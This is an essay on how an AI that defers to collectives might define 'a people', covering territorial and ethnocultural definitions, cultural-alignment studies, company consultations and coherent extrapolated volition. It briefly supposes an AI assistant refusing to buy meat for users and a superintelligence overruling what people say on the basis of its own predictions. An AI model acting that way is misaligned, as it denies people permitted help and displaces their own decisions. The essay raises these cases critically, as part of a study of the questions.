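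Group C is tied, so the AI needs a tie-breaking rule, and 0.3 million people lose either way. The number of people of mixed descent who lose depends on how the AI assigns them to groups. If it puts them all in one group, 0.2 million lose, but if it lets each family choose, nobody has to lose, because supporters of AI teachers can join A and opponents can join B. Membership would then reflect people's opinion of AI teachers more than their ancestry.

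The total falls as the units get smaller, but this is no evidence that ethnic groups are the right unit. If a unit has *f* people for and *a* against, the smaller number loses. Adding up the losers in separate units never gives more than the number who would lose in one combined vote:

Σ min(*f*, *a*) ≤ min(Σ*f*, Σ*a*)

Dividing the population by birth month could not increase the number of losers either, and letting each person decide alone would reduce it to zero. The totals also don't measure how strongly people feel or the cost of running separate systems.

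The rule for settling overlaps can matter more than the choice of unit. Suppose the AI recognises all the ethnic groups and lets any of them veto AI teaching throughout the state. Group B's veto then keeps the AI out of every school, against the wishes of 7.2 million people. The AI also can't always give each group its own answer. For example, A and B would have to share one decision on whether an AI may run the national electricity grid.

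Neither definition clearly identifies the province as a people, because it is not the whole state or the whole of group B. The province resembles Sidama in Ethiopia, where an ethnic claim led to a vote of all residents.

### Whose standing changes

A group has standing with an AI if the AI treats the group's decision as the decision of a people. The table compares the two definitions for six kinds of group. Some entries depend on how the AI assigns individuals to groups.

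| Group | Territorial definition | Ethnocultural definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stateless nations, such as the Kurds | Lose standing: their members count as parts of several states' peoples | Gain standing as one people, even across borders |
| Dispersed groups, such as the Roma | Lose standing as a group, though members count where they live | Gain standing unless the definition requires a common territory, as Ethiopia's does |
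| Migrants | Gain a say where they live if residence counts, but not if only citizenship does | Keep a say in their people of origin, but may have none in the people around them |
| People of mixed descent | Count once, like their neighbours | May count twice, once or not at all |
| Civic nations, such as the Swiss | Gain standing as one people | Lose standing to their language groups, unless a shared political culture is enough |
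| Displaced populations, such as the Sahrawi refugees | Lose their say if only present residents count | Keep their say wherever they live |

An AI using the territorial definition would treat displaced populations differently if it followed the EU courts' rulings on Western Sahara, but it would still count the displaced Chagossians only as part of the Mauritian people.

Migrants are probably the largest group affected by the choice between counting residents and counting citizens. The UN estimated that about 304 million people lived outside their country of birth in 2024, although many had become citizens of their new country.

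When a group gains standing, its members do not always benefit. For example, a Kurd in Turkey who disagrees with most other Kurds might prefer to vote as a citizen of Turkey.

### Countries as the unit in AI research

An AI that had no vote to consult could try to infer a collective's wishes from survey data. Researchers already compare language models' answers with those of human populations, and call a close match cultural alignment. This research measures resemblance rather than deference, since a model can give typically Danish answers without leaving any decision to Danes. But an AI that relied on the same data to infer a collective's wishes would also adopt the data's division of people into groups.

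*CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on culture and language technology, reports that 72.8% of the papers it covers use language as the main stand-in for culture, 22.2% use a country or region, and 5% use something else. Researchers often use language to represent a country rather than an ethnocultural group. For example, *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) treats a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane. Portuguese is harder to match to one country because it could indicate Portugal or Brazil, whose inhabitants have distinct values.

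Studies that compare models with surveys of values mostly group people by country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had ten models answer a 24-question survey as "an average person from" each of 20 countries. The models' answers differed much less between countries than real populations' answers do. A country near the global average, such as India, could therefore look well represented by accident. To correct for this, the study divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' error for that country. The United States scored highest at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13, and Bangladesh came last at 0.59.

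Naming a country in the prompt doesn't always bring a model's answers closer to that country's. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models on six countries. Without a country in the prompt, five were closest to the United States. When told to answer as a French person, all eight gave answers closer to American survey results than to French ones.

A user's country can also affect ordinary advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that the country a user claimed to come from was the dominant signal in the answers of all three models it tested. A model that adjusts its advice this way in effect assigns the user to a territorial group, even if the user belongs to a minority with different customs.

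### The case for country data

Country data are easy to get. The World Values Survey and the European Values Study put similar questions to nationally representative samples in 92 countries. Few ethnic groups have comparable survey data.

People's opinions also vary a lot by country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models' answers to 47 European Social Survey questions with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. It scored each person on how closely their answers matched each model's. Depending on the model, country alone explained 7% to 28% of the differences in these scores. That was at least about as much as 15 social characteristics explained together, including education, income and religion.

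When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that each country had roughly the same social make-up, the gaps between countries hardly changed. Differences in, say, the share of graduates or farmers therefore explain little of those gaps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores of Sweden and Bulgaria differed by 0.09, more than those of any two groups defined by the same social characteristic.

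This is good evidence that country is more than a convenient label, but most of the differences in the study remained unexplained. Country and social characteristics together explained 28% to 43% of them, more than either did separately. On 21 questions about personal values, country mattered much less for most models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions partly capture each country's politics and media. An AI could therefore give countries more or less weight depending on which questions it asked.

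Survey researchers have had a similar dispute about national differences in values. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who defend nations as powerful cultural units. The two positions are partly compatible, because a person's country can be the best single predictor of their values and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

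The study records whether respondents feel part of their country's ethnic majority, which puts all minorities into one category. It therefore doesn't directly compare countries with ethnic groups. Someone choosing between the two definitions would want to know whether Hungarian speakers in Slovakia answer more like other Slovaks or more like Hungarians across the border, and the study can't show this.

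### What national averages hide

In the invented state, 72% of the population favours AI teachers, but support is 90% in A, 20% in B and 50% among everyone else. A model asked to answer as the average citizen could represent the country accurately and still misrepresent most members of B.

*EvalMORAAL* (2025), which compares models' moral judgements with international surveys, lists among its limitations that national averages merge the views of urban and rural people, different generations and minorities. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) adds that the usual ways of comparing models with groups ignore disagreement within each group.

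Treating India as a single unit can leave out many regional differences. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people from five regions about everyday customs, such as gifts for new parents. Every region had a clear answer to 132 questions, but all five gave the same answer to only 52 (39.4%). When eight AI models had to choose an answer for India without being told the region, they picked answers from central and northern India 30–40% more often than expected.

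The study probably overstates the disagreement, because it had only five participants per region and counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Each region also contains several language groups, so the regions are not ethnocultural peoples. Smaller units might show even more variation, or only more noise.

A good national match can also hide a poor match for religious minorities. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested models on public opinion in India, East Asia and Southeast Asia. The models generally matched opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities, and often amplified negative stereotypes. In the European data, Muslims had the lowest average match of any social group that Wightman and colleagues examined.

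In *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), participants from five countries judged whether someone should follow a local custom or a personal preference. They agreed with one another least when the scene was set in their own country, which suggests that people see more variety at home. The choices of the AI models tested depended much more on the country in the scene than on the people's age or gender. The models could match the majority's choice but were poor at reproducing how divided participants were, with a correlation of at most 0.24. The difference between a 51% and a 95% majority could matter a great deal for an AI that defers to collectives.

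#### Predicting members instead of asking them

An AI could try to avoid averages by simulating every member of a group. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested a version of this on 42 survey questions in 30 countries. Two models predicted real respondents' answers from descriptions of them. When the descriptions gave only age and gender, the predicted country averages had essentially no correlation with the real ones (median −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the median to 0.52, and further personal details brought no consistent improvement.

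Predictions for individuals within a country remained close to useless. The median correlation was at most 0.028, while a simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21. The language models apparently linked one set of predictions to each country's name and applied it to everyone there. They also ranked countries in the wrong order on 11 questions, mostly because they misread which end of a numerical scale meant "yes". Labelling the ends in words largely fixed this.

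Wang used open models with seven and eight billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's leading systems, so the exact figures may differ for those systems. The study still shows how an AI could appear to consult millions of individuals while consulting only 30 national stereotypes.

Training a model on poorly represented groups can help those groups but harm others. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) divided survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They trained a Polish model on the five groups it represented worst, all of them American. Its error for those five fell by 16.8%, but afterwards the worst-represented groups were all elderly Chinese. This result concerns a single survey question about the importance of God. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup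 Values?* (2026) used a larger dataset and found that training improved the average match but often widened the gaps between subgroups.

### Whom AI companies have consulted

A company can also ask people directly how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people reasonably disagree.

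OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found about 80% agreement. It adopted some of the changes the responses suggested and set others aside. The company consulted the respondents but kept the final decision.

The participants varied in age, gender, race and education, but OpenAI pooled their answers and looked for shared preferences. It did not ask what any people, territorial or ethnocultural, had decided, and the sample was too small to determine that. If a third of the participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries averaged about 37 each. A group making up 20% of such a country, like B in the invented state, would have had about seven participants, and a group making up 4% would have had one or two. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample was small and that the English requirement introduced selection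 bias. It also says that no single default will satisfy everyone where cultures are divided.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Meta held a forum the same year with more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Both consultations recruited by country, so members of stateless nations and dispersed groups could take part only as individual residents of the chosen countries.

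In March 2026 OpenAI said that it was still investing in collective alignment. It is also adapting its models for individual states. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that want AI suited to their laws, languages and values. The first pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum.

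Some of OpenAI's rules apply whatever a government wants. Localisation may change a model's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts it presents, and nobody may use the models for persecution or large-scale exclusion. These rules protect members of minorities but do not give a minority a say in how the model behaves. OpenAI does not explain what it would do if a government and a minority in its country, such as the ethnic Russians who make up about a fifth of Estonia's residents, wanted different things from the same model.

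## Which definition a superintelligence should adopt

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. If it deferred to collectives, its definition of a people could matter more than any court's. There seems to be no published work on which definition it should use. Lawyers and political philosophers have argued about states, while writers on AI have mostly considered individuals or humanity as a whole. We can therefore only infer how the legal reasons apply to a superintelligence, and the results depend on how much power it has. It resembles a court if it only advises governments, but is closer to an empire if it can run schools, allocate land and stop armies.

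### Reasons for the territorial definition

Governments keep inherited borders mainly because they expect changes to cause war, and the evidence partly supports that expectation. An advisory AI should take this risk seriously. If it announced that the northerners of the invented colony were a people entitled to leave, separatists would gain a powerful argument, and the government might attack them before they could use it.

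A superintelligence that could stop armies would need the rule less, because it could move a border and prevent the fighting. But it would then be keeping the peace by force among people who objected, and that is hard to call deference. In either case, the fear of war is a reason not to move borders without agreement, but the AI could still recognise the northerners as a people inside the existing border.

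States also like the territorial definition because it is easy to apply. This would matter even to an AI that could study every dialect and read every parish register, because more information would not settle most of the hard cases. More facts about Quebec, for example, would not resolve the disagreement over whether the Québécois or all Canadians should decide its future.

A clear test also lets people check the AI's decisions. If the AI tells the inhabitants of a valley that they are not a people, they should be able to see why. Under a territorial rule they can check its answer against a map, but if it has weighed thousands of facts about their culture, they have to trust its judgment.

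The territorial test is less clear than it looks. In *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, Miller examines the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's defence of it. Waldron holds that the people of each territory may work out their own laws without outside interference, and that Portuguese rule over Mozambique violated this principle. Miller objects that this assumes Mozambique was a separate territory rather than a distant district of Portugal. Waldron's other examples do not supply a common test of what makes a territory separate. Ireland lay across the sea from Britain but elected members of the British parliament, whereas Ottoman Palestine had no democratic government but was connected by land to the rest of the empire.

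Waldron follows Immanuel Kant, who argued that people who cannot avoid living side by side must share a system of law. An AI might try to use this criterion to find territories by mapping who trades and quarrels with whom. According to Miller, the criterion would give clear answers in a world of small, distant islands, but most human populations have no clear gaps between them. Where there is a gap, a political border probably caused it. An AI that mapped interactions would therefore rediscover many of the borders it was supposed to be testing.

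A rule against basing political rights on ancestry would be especially important for a superintelligence, which could probably classify people by ancestry more accurately than any official. Equal treatment regardless of descent is a strong reason to count every resident of whichever unit votes. It does not help to choose the unit, because residents of the north can vote as equals among themselves just as they can in the whole colony.

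Finally, existing states accept the territorial definition, largely because it protects them. Their acceptance matters to a company that needs permission to build data centres and to an AI that governments can switch off, but it would matter much less to an AI that no government could stop. The views of existing governments would still deserve some weight, because governments are the main bodies through which people make decisions together. But a government that refuses to recognise a minority as a people may be the one mistreating it, so its refusal should not decide whether the minority is one.

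### Reasons for the ethnocultural definition

Margalit and Raz defend self-government for cultural groups that need it to protect their culture and their members' self-respect. A superintelligence could weaken the factual part of this argument by reducing the northerners' need for a state to keep their culture safe. It could teach every subject in the northern language, interpret in courts and hospitals, and help keep northern newspapers going at almost no cost.

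But the northerners would then depend on the AI as they once depended on the majority's goodwill. The AI might also influence their culture more than any education ministry, since their children would grow up talking to it. They might care less about having their own parliament and more about how the AI taught northern history. The argument therefore still supports giving cultural groups a say, especially over how the AI behaves among them.

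The wish to end rule by another group applies directly to rule by a superintelligence. In a passage that Miller quotes, Waldron asks why an empire that settled local disputes fairly would not be good enough. He answers that it would solve the problem, but "not in a respectful way", because the people involved may have their own view of how to settle their disputes. A superintelligence that governed well without asking anyone would be open to the same objection.

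Miller replies that once the empire has gone, a local majority may impose its will on a minority, and doubts that this is more respectful than imperial rule. The northerners could make the same objection about the coast and the hills. Irish members were a small minority in the British parliament, but so were the members from every region of England. In Stilz's view, as Miller describes it, Ireland's claim rested on the alienation left by past oppression. An AI should therefore ask both whether a group's members can vote and whether the group accepts the state as its own.

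The ethnocultural definition also avoids treating a conqueror's border as the boundary of a people. In Kant's theory, as Miller reads it, how a state acquired its borders is morally irrelevant, even if it took in some of its people by force. An AI that adopted whatever borders existed on the day it was switched on would give governments a reason to seize land beforehand, because they might then keep it permanently.

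Using borders from an earlier date would give states less incentive to seize territory before a superintelligence is built, but even perfect historical knowledge would not determine which date it should use. Its developers could more easily announce now that it will not recognise conquests made after the announcement. This would protect the victims of future wars and leave older wrongs to negotiation.

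### Dividing decisions between groups in one place

Two states cannot normally govern the same village, but an AI could let different groups decide different matters there. Coastal and northern families could each choose their own curriculum and holidays, while all residents voted on the roads. Estonia did something similar under a 1925 law that let minorities elect cultural councils to run schools and tax their members. The country's Germans and Jews set up such councils. Members signed a register and could live anywhere in the country.

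A superintelligence could run hundreds of such arrangements at once and predict where they would conflict, but some decisions have the same result for everyone nearby. A dam floods the whole valley or none of it, and an army cannot defend only the northerners' houses on a mixed street. Waldron (2011), in *The Principle of Proximity*, argues that people have their most frequent and varied conflicts with those who live beside them, and that managing these conflicts requires a dense body of law under a state. Northern herders and coastal farmers could follow different customs, but they would still need a common rule for cattle that damage crops.

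Schooling can partly be tailored to each child. AI tutors could teach children in the same room in different languages, so a village with only three coastal pupils would not need a separate school for them. But the parents in a mixed marriage may want different things for the same child, and the child may disagree with both. Some families also want all the village's children to learn together in one language, and better technology cannot satisfy both these families and those who want separate lessons.

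### Five policies

The table applies five possible policies to the invented colony after independence.

| Policy | Who decides whether the north joins the neighbouring state | Who decides the language of northern schools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territorial | All residents of the new state | The new state's government, unless it delegates |
| Ethnocultural | The northern people, possibly including their kin across the border | The northern people |
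| A different definition for each kind of question | Residents of the north and of the whole state, who must both agree | Each language group, for its own children |
| Groups formed by individual choice | Nobody clearly, because several groups share the land | The group that each family joins |
| Individuals only | No group: the AI combines the wishes of everyone affected | Each family, where the choices do not conflict |

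The best argument for a territorial policy is that it counts everyone once, by a rule that outsiders can check. The AI could also work through existing courts and parliaments. The best objection is that the northerners may lose every vote on the things they care about most, in a state whose borders they did not choose.

Miller's argument about trust between fellow nationals can support an ethnocultural policy. Members can also see what the nation does in their name as partly their own work. But Miller concedes that this is difficult for groups such as recent immigrants, who would count as co-authors of policies they may deeply oppose. *Territorial Conflict and Territorial Rights* argues that it is prudent to consider what cultural nations want when setting or revising borders, but denies that they are uniquely suited to self-determination. This middle position seems sensible for an AI too.

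An AI could combine the territorial and ethnocultural definitions by using them for different questions. Bauböck, in *Paradoxes of self-determination and the right to self-government*, treats self-government for national minorities and the territorial integrity of a multinational state as closely linked. Gans, in *National Self-Determination: A Sub- and Inter-State Conception*, would give every national group a set of rights in its main homeland, normally inside the existing state. The best argument for using both definitions is that different decisions affect different people. A border affects everyone who lives near it, while the language of a school mainly affects the families who use the school.

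The objection is that somebody has to sort the questions. The northerners see a mine under northern pasture as a question about their way of life, while the government sees it as a question about national revenue. If the AI does the sorting, it will settle many disputes just by classifying them.

If individuals could choose their group, officials would not have to judge anyone's ancestry, and people of mixed descent could join whichever group they liked. This might work well for religious life and some schooling. But people rarely choose their neighbours, and a group that forms by choice has no obvious claim to land where others also live. Kant's requirement to share a system of law applies whether or not people consent. Free choice of group also does little for people if the group's members can turn newcomers away.

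Using different definitions for different questions seems the most defensible of the four policies that rely on groups. The reasons for the territorial definition mostly concern borders and votes, while protecting a way of life mostly concerns language, schools and customs. A default rule could limit the AI's power to classify questions. It would treat a question as territorial if the answer had to be the same for everyone in a place, and any affected group could challenge the classification before a human court.

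This rule would still have treated the Endorois badly. The decision to make Lake Bogoria a game reserve had to be made for everyone, but it mattered far more to the people who had lived there than to other Kenyans. The policy therefore also needs firm rights for minorities over land their way of life depends on.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Deferring only to individuals might make a definition of a people unnecessary. The best-known proposal along these lines is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A without knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant the request without helping. Yudkowsky wants a superintelligence to act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The proposal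 works roughly as follows:

1. The AI models the minds of all living people, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It estimates how their wishes would change with more knowledge, more time to think and more experience of growing up together.
3. It looks for wishes that agree, or "cohere". Strength counts as well as numbers, so a firm wish of 10% of humanity may cancel a weak and confused wish of 60%.
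4. It acts on strong agreement, and needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.
5. It leaves other questions open, and if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it stops safely.

CEV is only meant as a starting point, and people's extrapolated wishes could replace it with something else. When the essay appeared, Yudkowsky was already revising the rules about how much agreement an action needs. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds that CEV is too difficult a goal for the first AI anyone builds.

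Peoples play no part in the procedure. Yudkowsky notes that the starting program would not specify whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine. If the people concerned would agree after enough reflection, the AI could act on their answer. Otherwise, it would normally leave the matter to them.

But CEV still combines everyone's wishes into one result for humankind. Yudkowsky rejected giving each person's extrapolated wishes separate effect as a starting point, because separate processes cannot redesign the rules for how they interact, while a collective process can later give individuals control over their own lives. He calls this a "one-way hatch". The same argument seems to count against starting with a fixed set of sovereign peoples, since nobody outside the set could correct it. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* considers basing CEV on only part of humankind, but a separate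 CEV for each people would again require a definition of "a people".

Small peoples have reason to worry about a single result for everyone. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. The proposed safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who could review the result and stop the AI but not edit the result. Arbital adds that a minority with strong wishes should usually prevail over a majority that hardly cares, for example through a sort of parliament in which people use their limited influence on what matters most to them.

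One version of that parliament would give hostile minorities far too much power, a criticism by Thomas Cederborg that Yudkowsky accepts in a 2023 note on the page. If bargaining failed, one person chosen at random would decide everything. Suppose 99% of people would choose a good future for everyone, worth 1 to each person in the majority, and 1% would choose a terrible one, worth −100 to each of them. Without a bargain, the majority can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. That is worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand almost everything in return for doing no harm. If peoples bargained under the same rule, a people that hated its neighbours would gain bargaining power from that hatred.

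CEV also handles cultural difference awkwardly. Arbital would include uncontacted tribes, because ignoring powerless living people would be unfair. But respecting each member's extrapolated wishes may not protect the tribe. A villager who had learned everything the AI knew would be far removed from the village's way of life, and might want things that nobody there wants now.

Deferring to individuals cannot always replace group decisions, because one person cannot keep a language alive or manage a common pasture. Holder, in *Self-determination as a basic human right*, finds that the draft UN declaration on indigenous peoples treated self-determination for peoples and human rights for individuals as mutually necessary. A defender of CEV can reply that people who value their group will want the AI to defer to it, and that CEV would account for this. This reply works well when people agree about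 who belongs to the group, but the AI still needs a definition when they disagree.

### Binding an AI to collective judgments

CEV relies on predicted wishes, but recent work on democratic alignment considers giving actual people a say. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove who is right. If an AI imposes disputed values, its makers therefore cannot justify those values by proving them correct. Letting everyone affected help choose the values might justify them politically.

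Steingrüber and Baum see coercion as the strongest reason to require this. Their example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Users who can easily switch to another AI or go to a shop are not coerced, but they might be if everyone had to shop through that assistant. By this reasoning, the case for collective control is strongest for a single superintelligence that nobody can avoid. If each people could choose among several AIs, any one AI's classification of that people would matter less, though the AIs would still have to agree about the dam.

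Collective decisions might also be more accurate. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the electorate grows, if voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that real voters often meet these conditions. Members of one people seem especially unlikely to judge independently, because they tend to share teachers, newspapers and leaders. The question of which state the north should belong to may also have no correct answer.

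Bachmann and colleagues suggest treating a finished AI system as a voting rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome, and testing it for the properties of a good voting rule. One standard property is anonymity, which means the result does not depend on which voter holds which preference. An AI that gave northerners a veto because of their language would fail this test, while one that counted all residents equally would pass. But a defender of the veto would say that the northerners are a separate people and should not be part of the same count. The test cannot settle whether they are a separate people, because it takes the set of voters as given.

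Steingrüber and Baum similarly point out that every democratic procedure rests on assumptions, such as the equality of votes, that it cannot justify by itself and that some of the people affected may reject. They also worry that everyone affected may agree on too little to guide an AI.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a group has no single will independent of how one measures it. In their example, seven voters, who could be seven villages in the north, rank three options. Four rank union with the neighbouring state first, then autonomy, then full integration into the new state. Two prefer autonomy, then integration, then union. The last prefers integration, then autonomy, then union. Union wins if only first choices count, but autonomy wins by 9 points to 8 if a first choice earns two points and a second choice one. So even when everyone agrees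 who the northerners are, what they have decided can depend on the voting method.

Revel and Pénigaud would let AI systems summarise public opinion to help people understand one another, but would not make the summaries binding. People cannot see how a language model weighs their words the way voters can see how their ballots count, and they cannot hold the model responsible as they can an official. Better tools for inspecting models might partly answer this objection. Revel and Pénigaud also worry that people may not feel qualified to resist a judgment they believe to be superintelligent, and this is harder to answer.

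The argument doesn't undermine ordinary votes, but it is a serious problem for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI acts on its predictions. Yudkowsky expects direct votes to take over once people are wise enough for their decisions to match their deeper wishes. Until then, the AI could overrule what people say on the basis of its predictions.

A superintelligence that defers to peoples should prioritize a fair vote, or a decision by institutions the people accept, over its own predictions. Groups without such institutions would be at a disadvantage, so the AI could give them time to form some. It should not treat their silence as consent.

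### Fixing today's peoples permanently

A list of peoples can become outdated quickly. A permanent list based on the colonies of 1940 would have left out Upper Volta, which France had temporarily abolished. Any list made now will probably contain similar accidents, and a superintelligence might enforce it for much longer than any empire has lasted.

Arbital describes a hypothetical in which the ancient Greeks program an AI with their own values, including glorious death in battle, and so bind everyone who comes after them. It recommends starting with a simple group, all living humans, and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include anyone else, because adding others at the start could make a mistake permanent. Giving peoples veto rights carries the same risk, because veto holders can block any reform of the vetoes. Yudkowsky similarly argues that political compromise is almost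 impossible to abolish if abolishing it also requires a compromise. If existing states had to approve every new people, few minorities inside them would qualify.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that alignment cannot be solved once and for all because different people want different things from the same system. LaCroix would manage it through continuing institutions in which affected communities can contest and reshape decisions. For decisions about which groups count as peoples, this could mean regular reviews, a way for new groups to apply, and human judges independent of the states concerned.

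### Reshaping groups to gain standing

An open list gives people a reason to change their groups. If every people has one vote, the people of the coast can get two votes by declaring their fishermen and farmers separate peoples. They gain nothing by splitting if votes depend on the number of members, but then large peoples can outvote small ones. Vetoes create the strongest incentive, because any group with one can block everyone else, however few members it has.

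Groups could also recruit people of mixed descent, move settlers or exaggerate threats. AI would make some of this easier, since a party could produce schoolbooks, songs and a standard spelling for a new people within days. A superintelligence might detect forged registers and fake accounts but would find sincerity harder to judge, because parents who adopt an identity to get better land may raise children who would die for that identity.

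The AI could also change the groups themselves. If it taught two neighbouring dialect groups in one standard language, their grandchildren might be one people, and the AI would be right to count them as one, even though nobody had decided on the merger. To prevent this, the AI could offer lessons in each dialect and ask both groups before standardising anything.

Waiting periods would discourage opportunists. The AI could count new memberships only after ten years, and never in a dispute that had already begun. But this would also delay recognition for groups with a genuine claim. A reasonable compromise is to make it easy to obtain modest rights, such as lessons in a group's own language, but require much stronger evidence before a new group can claim land or block other people's decisions.
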